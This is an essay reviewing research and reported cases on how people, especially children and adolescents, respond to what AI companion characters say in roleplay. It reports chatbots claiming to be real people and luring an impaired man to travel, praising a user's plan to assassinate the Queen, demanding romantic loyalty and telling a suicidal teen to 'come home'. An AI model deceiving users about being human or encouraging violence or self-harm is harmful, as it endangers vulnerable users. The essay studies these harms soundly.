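The result is suggestive, but the study was small. Each of the two shifts has a standard error of 0.13, so Appel and Richter's data are stronger evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew. A later meta-analysis, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), combined 14 studies that compared a story with a plain message making the same kind of case, such as a brochure. Stories had a small advantage at first (0.14 standard deviations) and about the same advantage an average of about two months later (0.16). For beliefs alone, the meta-analysis found no reliable difference between stories and plain messages at either point. However, it tested whether stories persuade better than plain messages, while Appel and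 Richter tested whether a story persuades at all.

Despite these experimental results, most of what adults read in novels doesn't change their view of the world. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical paper, proposes that several mental processes mostly keep memories of fiction and fact apart, including remembering the source and judging whether the content makes sense. The fictional claims that people do come to believe tend to be plausible, and readers repeat fewer errors from fantasy and science fiction than from stories with realistic settings. By that logic, an AI companion presented as an ordinary person with an office job is riskier than one presented as a fantasy creature.

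### Who is telling the story

Readers also respond to a fictional narrator somewhat as they would to a real informant. Three experiments used two versions of a first-person story with the same planted errors. The narrator was dependable or well informed, with an excellent memory, in one version and careless and forgetful in the other. In the first experiment, readers repeated 41% of the errors from the reliable narrator and 32% of those from the unreliable one. In the second, which put more stress on the narrator's expertise, they repeated 53% and 39%. In the third, 105 students judged statements true or false as fast as they could. They accepted 71% of the false statements from the credible narrator and 58% of those from the unreliable one, compared with 42% of false statements that had not been in the story.

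The less credible narrator did less harm than the credible one, but she still left readers worse off than having no narrator. Readers gave the credible narrator credit for her memory and learning even though both were fictional. An AI companion that remembers a user's birthday, job and last argument with a sister may well seem an expert on that user. This possibility is worrying, but it is a guess, because no narrator in these experiments knew anything about the readers.

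### When a poor memory helps

In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005) gave stories to younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type. The healthy older adults picked up errors from the stories, but fewer than the younger adults did. The people with dementia were less affected by the stories overall, and most affected when the situation reminded them that the stories might contain the answers.

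To repeat a story's claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, readers have to remember what the story said, because it isn't the answer they already know. This depends on episodic memory, the memory for particular events, which Alzheimer's disease damages early, so a person who forgets the story also forgets its errors. A story that correctly names the Pacific reminds readers of something they already know, which makes the answer come more easily even if they forget the story. In the study, correct versions of well-known facts helped every group.

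The test doesn't show that dementia protects people from companion AI, because it measured what participants could recall after the story was over. A chatbot can repeat its claim in every conversation, and its messages stay on the screen, so the user doesn't have to remember anything to be misled. Someone who forgets easily may also forget being told that the character is a machine.

### Bleed

All these experiments are about belief. Feelings are harder to test, and the best-known description of how they carry over from a game comes from live role-players, who physically act out their characters. They call it bleed-in when a player's feelings pass to the character, and bleed-out when the character's feelings pass to the player.

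Kapitany and colleagues accept most of the theory of cognitive quarantine as it applies to information. For example, a player whose character grows rich does not expect to find the money in their own bank account. But they argue that the theory describes players only as people who produce the pretence, and leaves out that other people can do things to them within the game. They add that people play partly to be moved. A player experiencing bleed normally still knows where the feeling came from.

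Bleed is directly relevant to a user whose companion has just told them they are worthless, but the kind of support for it differs from that for learning errors. Kapitany and colleagues offer a theoretical argument with examples, but don't measure how often bleed happens, how long it lasts or who is prone to it. The examples are believable and resemble Replika users' accounts of distress.

### Two men who acted

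Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had had a stroke almost ten years earlier and had recently got lost near his home, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*. In March 2025 he set off with a suitcase to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. His family gave the transcripts to reporters. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes romantic conversations in which the persona repeatedly told him she was real, invited him to her apartment and gave him an address. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

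The transcripts record what the persona told Wongbandue. That he believed it was a real person is an inference, though a strong one, because he packed to go and meet it. The invitation clearly gave him a reason to travel, but his fall on the way was an accident, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) still describes the link between the chats and his death as alleged. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It confirmed that an internal policy document was authentic, and Reuters found no rule in it against a chatbot claiming to be real or proposing to meet.

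The reports do not establish that Wongbandue ever thought of the conversations as roleplay. If he didn't, knowing that roleplay is fiction could not have protected him. Meta's chats opened with a disclaimer that information might be inaccurate, but this did not clearly tell him that the woman he was writing to did not exist.

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, meaning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge at the Old Bailey in London sentenced him to nine years. The court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

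Chail's guilty plea establishes what he did, but not how much the companion contributed. The judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had homicidal thoughts before that. The companion may therefore have encouraged an intention that it didn't create. Chail meant what he said, but the companion replied as if he were playing, with a line that would have suited a spy story.

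These two cases show that adults can act on what a character tells them, and an age limit of 18 would not have excluded either man. They are too few to establish how often this happens or whether impairment and psychosis raise the risk.

### From oceans to personal remarks

Trivia is a poor stand-in for a remark like "Nobody would miss you", and results from it could overstate or understate the risk. Readers can miss a false fact about oceans because it hardly matters to the plot. An insult is the point of the sentence, so the user will notice it and may argue with it, and noticing errors did help Marsh and Fazio's students. However, a user can't look up who would miss them the way they could check a fact about the Atlantic, and a lonely person may find the remark plausible. Companions also repeat themselves, and repetition strengthened the effect in the story experiments.

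An older experiment is a little closer to roleplay because it involved judging a person. Marsh and Yang describe how the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had participants act as judges and read reports of robberies. Participants knew that the statements in red were false, but half of them had to do a second task while reading. When the red statements made the crime sound worse, the distracted participants recommended longer sentences, as if they had believed what they knew to be false. Gilbert's explanation is that people accept a statement as they understand it and need additional time and effort to reject it. A user absorbed in a quarrel with a character may not have that time. Studies of how audiences respond to fictional portrayals of suicide deal with far graver material than robberies or oceans, but a film doesn't talk to the viewer the way a roleplay character talks to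 the user.

An experiment could fill most of this gap in the evidence. Adults would spend half an hour in AI roleplay. For a third of them, the character would make one mild remark about the user within the story, such as that they are unusually good at noticing when people are upset. For another third, the chatbot would make the same remark out of character, and the rest would not hear it. Everyone would rate themselves on that trait, among many others, the same day and again two weeks later. Half would first get a reminder of where the remark came from, which Appel and Richter suggest might remove the delayed effect. The remark should be kind, because corrections don't fully undo what people have picked up and researchers shouldn't leave participants believing something cruel about themselves.

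Suppose the plain remark raises people's rating of themselves by 1 point and the in-character remark raises it by 0.4. The pretence frame has removed 60% of the effect. Researchers could repeat the experiment with any group, just as they have already tested children with the false-fact stories. If the frame removed only 20% of the effect in some group, knowing that the remark was fiction would protect that group less. If both remarks had twice the usual effect on a group, the frame would still remove 60%, and the group would be more sensitive to remarks of every kind but no worse than others at telling when a chatbot is playing a character.

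## How children take pretend speech

By age three, children can generally tell a game from real life, and for some years afterwards they often doubt true things as well as believe false ones. These findings, from later experiments, mostly contradict the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who argued in 1929 that children do not firmly distinguish fantasy from reality until about age 12. Common Sense Media also worries that young children may confuse the two. Children are much less sure what to make of a person who convincingly plays somebody else, and a chatbot speaking as a character presents a similar puzzle.

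### Following the game

The title of *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them* (Andrási and Király, 2023) comes from a preschooler who announced this new rule about a rug in the laboratory. Rules like this hold only because the players agree to them, and only while they play. Infants of 15 months already notice when somebody breaks a pretence, and from around age two children can work out what a partner will do in a game. In experiments by Paul Harris and his colleagues, two-year-olds kept track when the same object had one identity in one pretend scene and a different identity in the next.

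By age three, children can distinguish pretence from reality, and one pretend game from another. This is harder to establish for toddlers, but Andrási and Király point out that toddlers spend much of their time pretending and don't seem to form false beliefs as a result.

Children find it harder to recognize pretend feelings than pretend objects, and feelings matter more in AI roleplay, where characters often say that they are hurt or in love. In *Identifying Emotional Expressions*, 4- and 5-year-olds had to tell pretend crying from real crying in picture stories, and they did better when the crying happened during a game. In another study, most 4-year-olds understood that somebody who looks sad in pretend play isn't really sad, although they had not mastered the general difference between what people feel and what they show. The play setting seems to help a good deal, so a toy that says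 it is sad at bedtime, when nobody is playing, may confuse children more than one that says so during a game.

Children also draw inferences inside a game. *Preschoolers' extension and export of information from realistic and fantastical stories* (Weisberg and Hopkins, 2020) describes an experiment in which 2- to 4-year-olds watched two toy cats greet other animals with those animals' own sounds, such as "ribbit" for a frog. The experimenters then asked what a third cat would say. Children tended to have it copy the other animals too, although nobody had told them the rule.

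In their first study, Weisberg and Hopkins read 120 children aged 3 to 5 a story about a child with a cat called Mittens. Mittens said "meow", "good morning" or "chit chit", depending on the version. Some children heard a realistic story and others a magical one, in which a cereal box poured out its own cereal. The children were then asked what Mittens and some other animals would say in the story, and whether real cats can make such sounds. A child who confused the story with reality would tend to give the same answer to both questions. Weisberg and Hopkins conclude that preschoolers expect a story to stay consistent with itself and use what they already know to make sense of it. Adults answered similarly.

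This ability keeps developing until at least age 7, according to Martarelli and Mast (2013). *A plausible role of imagination in pretend play* explains that some psychologists think young children struggle to see that pretending involves the mind, while others think they can see it when the task is simple enough. A child who thinks that pretending to be a pirate just means acting like one may have less reason to wonder who or what is playing the pirate.

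### Doubting too much

Children can mistakenly believe in something imaginary, such as Santa Claus, or mistakenly reject something real. In *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction*, Woolley and Ghossainy (2013) argue that parents and researchers have paid far too much attention to the first mistake, and call young children "naïve skeptics".

When researchers showed 5- and 7-year-olds various television programmes, the 5-year-olds tended to say that everything happened only on TV, and they could not tell whether even the news was real. In a study of storybooks, only about 30% of 3- to 5-year-olds said that the main characters were real. Most storybook characters aren't, but about 60% of the time the children also denied that anybody like the main character could exist. In another experiment, children heard about unlikely but possible events, such as a person drinking onion juice. Four-year-olds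 correctly judged these events possible 22% of the time, 5-year-olds 50% and 8-year-olds 65%. Woolley and Ghossainy gave 4- and 6-year-olds an explanation of how an unlikely event could happen, along with a photograph of it, but this made no difference.

Young children may deny that unfamiliar things are possible because they can't yet judge how little they know. A 4-year-old who has never seen anyone drink onion juice concludes that nobody can. This tendency could protect a child from a character's false claims, but it could also lead the child to reject true ones, possibly including a notice that the character is a computer program.

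Children become less sceptical of a claim when people they trust vouch for it. Four-year-olds were very sceptical about Bible stories, but six-year-olds were more likely to accept them, presumably because of what they had heard from their families and religious communities. Preschoolers can even come to believe in a fantastical being that researchers have just made up, given the right evidence and testimony. An AI character that insists every day that it is real offers a kind of testimony too, but it is unknown whether children give it the same weight as a parent's word.

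The evidence conflicts on whether fantasy characters are safer roleplay companions for children than realistic ones. Adults repeat fewer errors from fantasy than from realistic stories. Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea (2018), in *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, expect realistic books to teach children facts better, since children tend not to apply information to the real world when they aren't sure it is real. In one study that fits this view, preschoolers heard that "popple flowers" give people hiccups. They were more likely to believe this of real popple flowers if the character in the story had found a ladybird than if she had found a fairy.

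However, Hopkins and Weisberg (2020), in *Investigating the effectiveness of fantasy stories for teaching scientific principles*, found nearly the reverse. They read preschoolers a story containing short lessons about seesaws and inherited traits. In one version the family dog came home muddy, in another it shrank to a tiny size, and in a third it turned back into a puppy. Across two studies, the 200 children generally learned both lessons best from the version with physically impossible events, such as the dog shrinking. Impossible events may surprise children into paying closer attention. Children therefore won't always dismiss what a fantastical character says.

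### When remembering more means believing more

Children may not become steadily better at keeping stories separate from facts as they grow older. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) had children in their early school years listen to stories containing correct and incorrect facts, then later take a general knowledge test. Children of all ages answered more questions correctly when the story had included the right answer, but only the older children repeated the stories' wrong answers.

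Fazio and Marsh's explanation is that the older children repeated more of the wrong answers because they were better at remembering them. This resembles the explanation for the people with dementia in Marsh's work on adults, since a person has to remember a false fact in order to repeat it. The older children are unlikely to have repeated more because they forgot where the wrong answers came from, as they remembered the source better than the younger ones did.

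Poor memory protected the younger children in the story experiment, but that doesn't make 5-year-olds safer than 8-year-olds with an AI companion, because a companion can repeat itself and repetition could make up for poor memory. Children already treat repetition as a sign of truth by age 5, according to research by Fazio described in Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020).

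### The person behind the part

In most of this research, a child plays with someone or listens to a story. In AI roleplay, the child also has to understand that the speaker isn't the character. The closest human equivalent to the AI is an actor, and children find acting considerably harder to understand than pretend play.

*Is It Oscar-Worthy?* (Goldstein and Bloom, 2015) contrasts the way parents pretend with children with realistic acting. Parents constantly signal that they are pretending, with extra eye contact, smiles in the wrong places, sing-song voices and big gestures. Good actors leave these signals out because they are trying to look real. To recognize acting, adults rely instead on conventions such as a stage, opening titles or a laugh track, which children have to learn.

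In the first of two experiments, 46 children aged 3 to 5 watched pairs of short videos. In each pair, the same actor did the same thing, such as dropping a glass and being sorry about it, once naturally and once with absurd exaggeration. The experimenter asked which was better. Adults strongly favoured the natural version, but the 3- and 5-year-olds showed no preference, and the 4-year-olds favoured the exaggerated one.

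In the second experiment, another 44 children first watched a clip of a boy acting naturally. Three-year-olds said the exaggerated videos were more like the boy's acting, while 5-year-olds correctly matched the natural ones. But both 4- and 5-year-olds thought the exaggerated acting was harder. Goldstein and Bloom suggest that children may not see natural acting as acting at all. If a child thinks the woman with the broken glass is really sorry, she doesn't seem to be doing anything difficult. Their laboratory had also found that until about age five, children almost always believe that actors feel what their characters feel.

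Goldstein went further in a report to the National Science Foundation (reproduced on Grantome), writing that children aged 3 to 5 attributed a character's physical and emotional states to the performer even when the performer was obviously pretending. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most 4-year-olds know that pretend sadness isn't real. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since a child who is playing a game, or looking at a picture of one, has more help recognizing the pretense than a child watching a stranger on a screen. Adults make related mistakes. Hugh Laurie, who played a doctor on television for years, says people often ask him for medical advice.

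These studies are small and provide only distant evidence, but they suggest a particular risk for companion AI because typed messages lack the sing-song voice and misplaced smile that can signal pretense, and a believable character is more like good acting than a parent playing at dragons. Designers could restore some of these signals, for example by giving a talking toy one voice for the dragon and a plainly different one when the game stops, though nobody has shown that this helps.

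### What children believe about machines

A child who looks past an AI companion's character finds a machine. Studies of how children understand machines address a separate question from how they take pretend speech, so they provide only indirect evidence here.

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 American children aged 6 to 10 over video calls. The children heard that a teacher, Ms. Shelby, and a "SmartBot" could both write texts and make pictures. They watched the SmartBot produce a short story about space and a picture of a dog, then decided which of the two had made each of 128 texts and pictures. They knew that exactly half came from each, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

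The children were right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for a group of 49 adults. Children did slightly better than chance with pictures of objects (54%) and worse than chance with texts (47%) and faces (43%), because they tended to credit the SmartBot's work to the teacher. There was no detectable difference by age between 6 and 10. Children who used more technology at home did worse, which gives little support to the idea that familiarity teaches children to spot AI. However, this correlation comes from 37 mostly well-off children and could easily be misleading.

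The adults' ten-point lead is real but modest, and the texts and pictures came from older models. With today's models, adults may have little advantage. The task also differs from AI roleplay because a child talking to a companion has usually opened an app or switched on a toy, which is a clue that the companion is a machine. The result is most relevant when a character claims to be a person typing somewhere, because it suggests that the writing alone will not reveal that the character is a machine.

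Langer and colleagues then asked the children what the SmartBot was like. Nearly all of them (95%) said that it was not alive, and only 22% said that it had feelings. But about half said that it could think for itself, make decisions and choose to do things, and it scored about as high as Ms. Shelby on these questions about agency. She scored higher on questions about inner life, such as having feelings and friends, but the children said "yes" to only about half of these even for her. The percentages for the SmartBot are therefore rough. Real teachers do have feelings, so the children may have been treating Ms. Shelby as a character in a story, or may have found the questions odd.

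Telling children that a robot has feelings can change how they respond to it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 6- to 9-year-olds pictures of four robots that were identical except for colour. The experimenter said that one could understand things, one could feel emotions such as love, one could feel hunger and pain, and one could do none of these. In the first study, 95 children rated how much they wanted to be friends with each robot. The robot with no mental abilities scored 1.2 out of 3, while the others scored between 2.2 and 2.4. Children thought the one with emotions was the nicest. In a later study, children trusted the robot that understood things over the one with emotions on factual questions, but not on social ones. An adult described the robots in these studies, so they don't show what happens when a robot or a character makes such claims about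 itself.

Children also trust machines as sources of facts. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 143 children aged 4 to 6 whether they would rather put science questions to a voice assistant such as Alexa or to another child, and the children preferred the assistant. An experimenter then read out an answer from each, one a proper explanation and the other circular. More children sided with the assistant, and on the first question, at least, the quality of its explanation made no detectable difference. A second experiment, with 167 children, replaced the other child with a classroom teacher, and children still favoured the assistant.

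That result gives reason to doubt that young children will notice when a machine talks nonsense, but it concerns a factual question, how fish breathe. Earlier research that Haber and colleagues cite found that children ask voice assistants about facts more than about personal matters, so a child who believes Alexa about gills won't necessarily believe what a roleplay character says about whether anyone likes them.

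### Toys that play along

There is very little direct evidence from children playing with a chatbot that plays a character. Toy companies now sell plush animals that run on language models and can hold open-ended conversations, but *If My Toy Could Talk* (October 2026) describes research on how children interact with them as limited. Earlier work with younger children found that the toys are hard to fit into pretend play. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) asked parents about an imagined chatbot that could be a patient, a teacher or a dragon, including whether their child would see it as a toy or a real playmate, but answering that question will require research with children themselves.

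*Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (UW News, 2026) describes how eight children responded to AI toys given to them by University of Washington researchers. The children began with curiosity and introductory questions, then moved on to frustration and dislike. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives some reason to doubt that children are enchanted by anything that talks.

Other work suggests that attachment matters. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) reports that children humanize AI more when it is funny, encouraging or apparently empathetic, which can lead them to trust it too much. Researchers sometimes build in these features deliberately. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes chatbots that play a 12-year-old with low vision, characters who have cancer, and worried adolescents whose confessions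 are meant to encourage the child to confide in return. These in-character statements have a purpose outside the story, and they work only if some of their effect carries over from it.

In the study closest to AI roleplay, *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), young children made up stories with an AI chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. Researchers measured how strongly the children believed the chatbot could see, hear, know or feel, and recorded activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that helps people think about other minds. Children who strongly believed that the chatbot could see or hear showed more activity there when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. These children may have been working hard to figure out the chatbot, and a parent's presence may have made this easier. Brain activity can't show what a child concluded, but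 the result suggests that a chatbot can puzzle children even when the story is simple.

### Confusion about the game and confusion about the partner

Suppose a 7-year-old plays a deckhand and the chatbot, playing the captain, says, "Nobody would miss you." The child might be confused about the game and think the captain is a real person on a ship somewhere, though this is unlikely by age seven. Or the child might be confused about the partner, knowing the captain is made up but still wondering whether the chatbot meant it.

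When a friend playing a pirate captain says something nasty to a child playing the deckhand, the child knows from experience that the friend likes them, and the two share a snack afterwards. The child has much less to go on with a chatbot. About half of the children in Langer and colleagues' study believed that the SmartBot could think for itself and make choices, and a child who believes this may conclude that a chatbot chose to be nasty. It would be more useful to tell this child that the program doesn't know them and has no opinion of them than to say that pirates aren't real, because the child is worried about what the chatbot thinks of them.

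The best-known case for protecting children from chatbots also centers on children's confusion about what they are talking to. In 2024, Nomisha Kurian, then an education researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that language models have an "empathy gap", meaning that they can produce sympathetic sentences but don't understand what a child feels or needs. She argued that children are especially likely to treat a chatbot as a lifelike confidant, so they tell it things and are vulnerable when it responds badly. In one of her examples, from 2021, Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge with an electric socket to a 10-year-old.

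Children mostly don't mistake fantasy for reality, and a strength of Kurian's argument is that it doesn't require them to. A child can know that a princess is pretend and still confide in the toy that plays her. Kurian's claim about the machines is also plausible for companions. One character that Common Sense Media tested was kind to a tester who worried about being fat, but was later dismissive of the worry.

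The evidence for Kurian's claim that children are more prone than adults to treat chatbots as people is thinner. Young children do trust voice assistants on science, and many believe that machines think and choose. However, few of the children in Langer and colleagues' study thought that the SmartBot had feelings, and the eight children in Washington grew tired of their toys. More importantly, the claim needs a comparison with adults. Adults in Langer and colleagues' study sorted the texts and pictures, but the published comparison doesn't cover what those adults believed about the SmartBot. Plenty of adults who use AI companions believe that the companions have some kind of self. Children may well be more vulnerable because they have less experience of cruel remarks and less power to get help, but Kurian gives a different reason.

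The research also concentrates on the wrong ages. Most experiments on pretence involve children between 2 and 6, and the studies of robots and AI-made content stop at 9 or 10. But in the United States, chatbot use rises steeply between 9 and 13. Almost none of these studies test how 11-year-olds interpret what a character says, and it would be a mistake to assume that findings about 4-year-olds apply to them.

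The experiment proposed for adults, in which a chatbot makes a kind remark in or out of character, could separate the two kinds of confusion if it also varied the partner. Children aged 5, 8 and 11 and a group of adults would play the ship game, half with a chatbot and half with a person they had just met. They would rate themselves two weeks later, and would also say whether the captain was real and whether their partner had meant the remark.

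Suppose the plain remark raises 8-year-olds' ratings by 1 point whoever makes it. If the captain's remark raises them by 0.2 points when a person plays him and by 0.7 when the chatbot does, the children understand the game but are unsure about the machine. If it raises them by 0.7 in both cases, the children have trouble with the game itself, and Piaget was closer to the truth than his critics think. If adults' results look the same as the children's, an age limit would need some other justification. Another group could play with a parent in the room, because a parent's presence seems to change how children respond to a chatbot, and families can arrange it without waiting for a company to redesign its product.

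## How adolescents take what a character says to them

Teenagers between 12 and 17 know what fiction is and, as Nina Vasan accepts, that AI companions are fantasy. If a character's words put adolescents at more risk than adults, confusion about fiction is probably not the reason. People worried about teenagers suggest other possible reasons: teenagers care more about acceptance and rejection, the character may be their first romance, they may become attached to it, and they may have little support elsewhere.

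### Four reasons for concern

Adolescents have a stronger need for social approval and are more sensitive to how others judge them, according to developmental research cited in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review written at the American crisis service Crisis Text Line. Zuromski and colleagues argue that this makes young people especially susceptible to AI companions built to form emotional connections. If a character says "Nobody would miss you", it might well hurt a 14-year-old more than a 40-year-old, because the remark is about belonging.

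But that research is about being judged by people. When a classmate insults a teenager, the rest of the class may hear about it, and the two still have to see each other at school. An insult from a character has no audience, and the teenager doesn't have to face the character again. The review describes no experiment that compares how teenagers and adults feel when a character rejects them. Sensitivity to approval may also have more effect on how much time teenagers spend with companions than on how much an insult hurts, because companions flatter far more than they insult, and a teenager who enjoys the approval will come back for more.

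The argument about first romance is that a teenager who has never had a partner has nothing to compare a character with. An adult who once lived with a jealous partner may recognise jealousy when a character demands that they take no interest in anyone else. The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is a few cases and interviews by Yu and colleagues, whose interviewees disagreed about it.

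Attachment is better documented, but mostly in adults, so the evidence doesn't distinguish teenagers from them. Most teenagers seem to react mildly to chatbots. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 Belgian secondary school students, with an average age of nearly 16, about My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. About 70% had used it. These users rated how often they felt various emotions after chatting, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The average was 2.0 for positive emotions such as inspiration and 1.6 for negative ones such as distress. Younger students were more likely to have used My AI and reported more positive emotions. This evidence is indirect, because most people don't use My AI for roleplay. It also dates from 2023, and a few students could have had very strong reactions without changing the averages much.

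Vanhoffelen and colleagues describe a study of Danish high-school students in which those who had supportive social conversations with chatbots were lonelier, and felt less supported by other people, than students who didn't use chatbots. Many parents don't know that their children use chatbots, and Zuromski and colleagues note that suicidal young people may avoid asking for help for fear that someone will tell their parents. Lack of support could make the pain of a cruel line last longer, though it doesn't make the line hurt more at first.

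### Who prefers a warm chatbot

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how teenagers see it, and which teenagers prefer a warm one. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs online in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them almost the same length.

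In one conversation, the chatbot used a relational style. It spoke in the first person, said it hated what had happened and promised, "I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, it used a transparent style, which was polite and informative and included a statement that AI doesn't experience feelings. Both chatbots gave similar advice, encouraging the student to speak to the group, and both conversations ended with the student planning to try.

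The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were:

| Quality | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational chatbot seemed more likeable, human-like, trustworthy and close than the other chatbot, but similarly helpful. It would be safer to say that the study didn't establish a difference in helpfulness, since that gap (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31) and missed statistical significance only in a model that also accounted for characteristics such as age or gender. Age made no clear difference to how human-like the chatbots seemed, although older adolescents trusted the relational one slightly less.

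Among the adolescents, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Among parents choosing for their child, 53% preferred the relational chatbot and 29% the transparent one. These figures leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither.

Parents rated their child's relationships with family and friends, and the adolescents rated their own stress and anxiety, on scales where 50 is the general population average and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships (46.6) than those who preferred the transparent style (51.9) or liked both (50.7). Parents rated their friendships about 4 points lower than those of adolescents who liked both. They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and anxiety (51.3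 against 44.9) than those who preferred the transparent style. Symptoms of depression did not differ reliably, but parents rated those and can miss them.

These differences are easy to exaggerate. The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had an anxiety score of 51.3, which is about average, while the roughly 35 who preferred the transparent one were unusually calm. Two thirds of those who expressed a preference chose the relational style, so it appeals to most adolescents and not just to a troubled minority.

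The study also shows an association with a preference for the relational chatbot, which isn't evidence of harm. The adolescents only read someone else's conversation and picked a chatbot, and nobody measured whether talking to the relational chatbot made them more dependent, lonelier or more anxious. Kim and colleagues say they can't tell whether distress leads adolescents to prefer such chatbots, whether using chatbots adds to the distress, or whether something else, such as parenting style, explains both.

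Neither chatbot played a character, so this is indirect evidence, mainly about exposure. If adolescents with difficult families do choose warmer companions, they may spend more time with them and encounter more harmful statements. The study can't show that any given statement would affect these adolescents more than others.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, from Orlando, Florida, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. This is the Florida lawsuit in which Character.AI made its free-speech argument. According to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), it was the first case in an American federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death.

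Setzer talked to many characters, but mostly to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series Game of Thrones. He often played a part himself, under names such as Daenero. The roleplay was romantic and often sexual, and Barron reports that he had never had a girlfriend. The character said it loved him. It asked him to "stay loyal to me" and to ignore other women's interest. Late in 2023 they began to talk about him "coming home" to the character. In their last conversation he asked what it would say if he came home right away, and it told him to do so.

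Other characters replied differently. When Setzer told one that played a therapist that he was thinking of suicide, it asked him not to act and suggested he turn to family, friends or a hotline. The company argued in court that its bot had explicitly discouraged suicide, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025). In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told the US Senate that the chatbot never told Setzer that it wasn't human or that he needed to talk to a human who could help. Both accounts may be accurate about different conversations.

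Accounts also differ on whether Setzer understood that the Daenerys bot wasn't real. Garcia's original complaint alleged that, like many children his age, he lacked the maturity to understand this. But Kevin Roose, who reported the death for The New York Times in October 2024, wrote that Setzer knew "Dany" was not a real person and that a language model produced her replies. A line on the screen told users that everything the characters said was made up.

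It's unclear from his journal whether he believed the chatbot had feelings. He wrote about Daenerys as if she were real and said that they both became depressed when they were apart, but people also write this way about characters they know are invented. The judge's summary of the amended complaint contains a more modest claim, that the chatbot's human-like design led him to ascribe "too much meaning to the text". A person can do that without believing the character is real.

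The case best illustrates the third route to harm, in which a user acts on what a character says. Setzer seems to have carried a feeling and then an intention over from the roleplay, whether or not he also carried over a false belief. If Roose is right, a clearer label would have done little, because Setzer already knew the information it would have contained.

The roleplay is still only alleged to have caused Setzer's death. He had told a therapist character that nobody loved or liked him. He was in trouble at school, his parents had taken away his phone a few days earlier, and a human therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. First romance, attachment and loneliness were all present, so this one case can't show which of them mattered, or whether an adult in the same state would have been safer. The case also complicates the idea that vulnerable users lack support. Setzer had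 a close family and a therapist, but his mother had never heard of Character.AI and the therapist didn't know he used it.

The courts never resolved these questions, and no jury heard evidence about what Setzer understood. When Judge Conway let most of the suit go ahead, including claims against Google, she had to treat Garcia's factual allegations as true, so her ruling doesn't confirm them. She dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Futurism. A trial was due in November 2026, but in January the companies agreed in principle to settle this suit and several others brought by families. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according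 to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

### When the danger is in a figure of speech

"Come home" is an ordinary thing for a character in a love story to say, and out of context neither a filter nor a parent would flag it. It became dangerous because of what Setzer apparently meant by it.

Engineers knew about this problem from working on Meena, a Google chatbot project that Character.AI's founders led before starting the company. Former members of the Meena team told Barron that they could easily get the chatbot to respond properly when a user talked openly about suicide, but it was much harder when the user spoke in metaphors or euphemisms, as depressed people often do.

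Zuromski and colleagues find that chatbots have become much better at responding to direct statements about suicide, but still do worse when a young person hints at it or reveals it gradually over many messages, as adolescents often do. In one study, a fictional teenage girl said she wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots tested supported the idea. Companion chatbots generally did worse than general assistants in crises involving adolescents, and offered fewer referrals to help.

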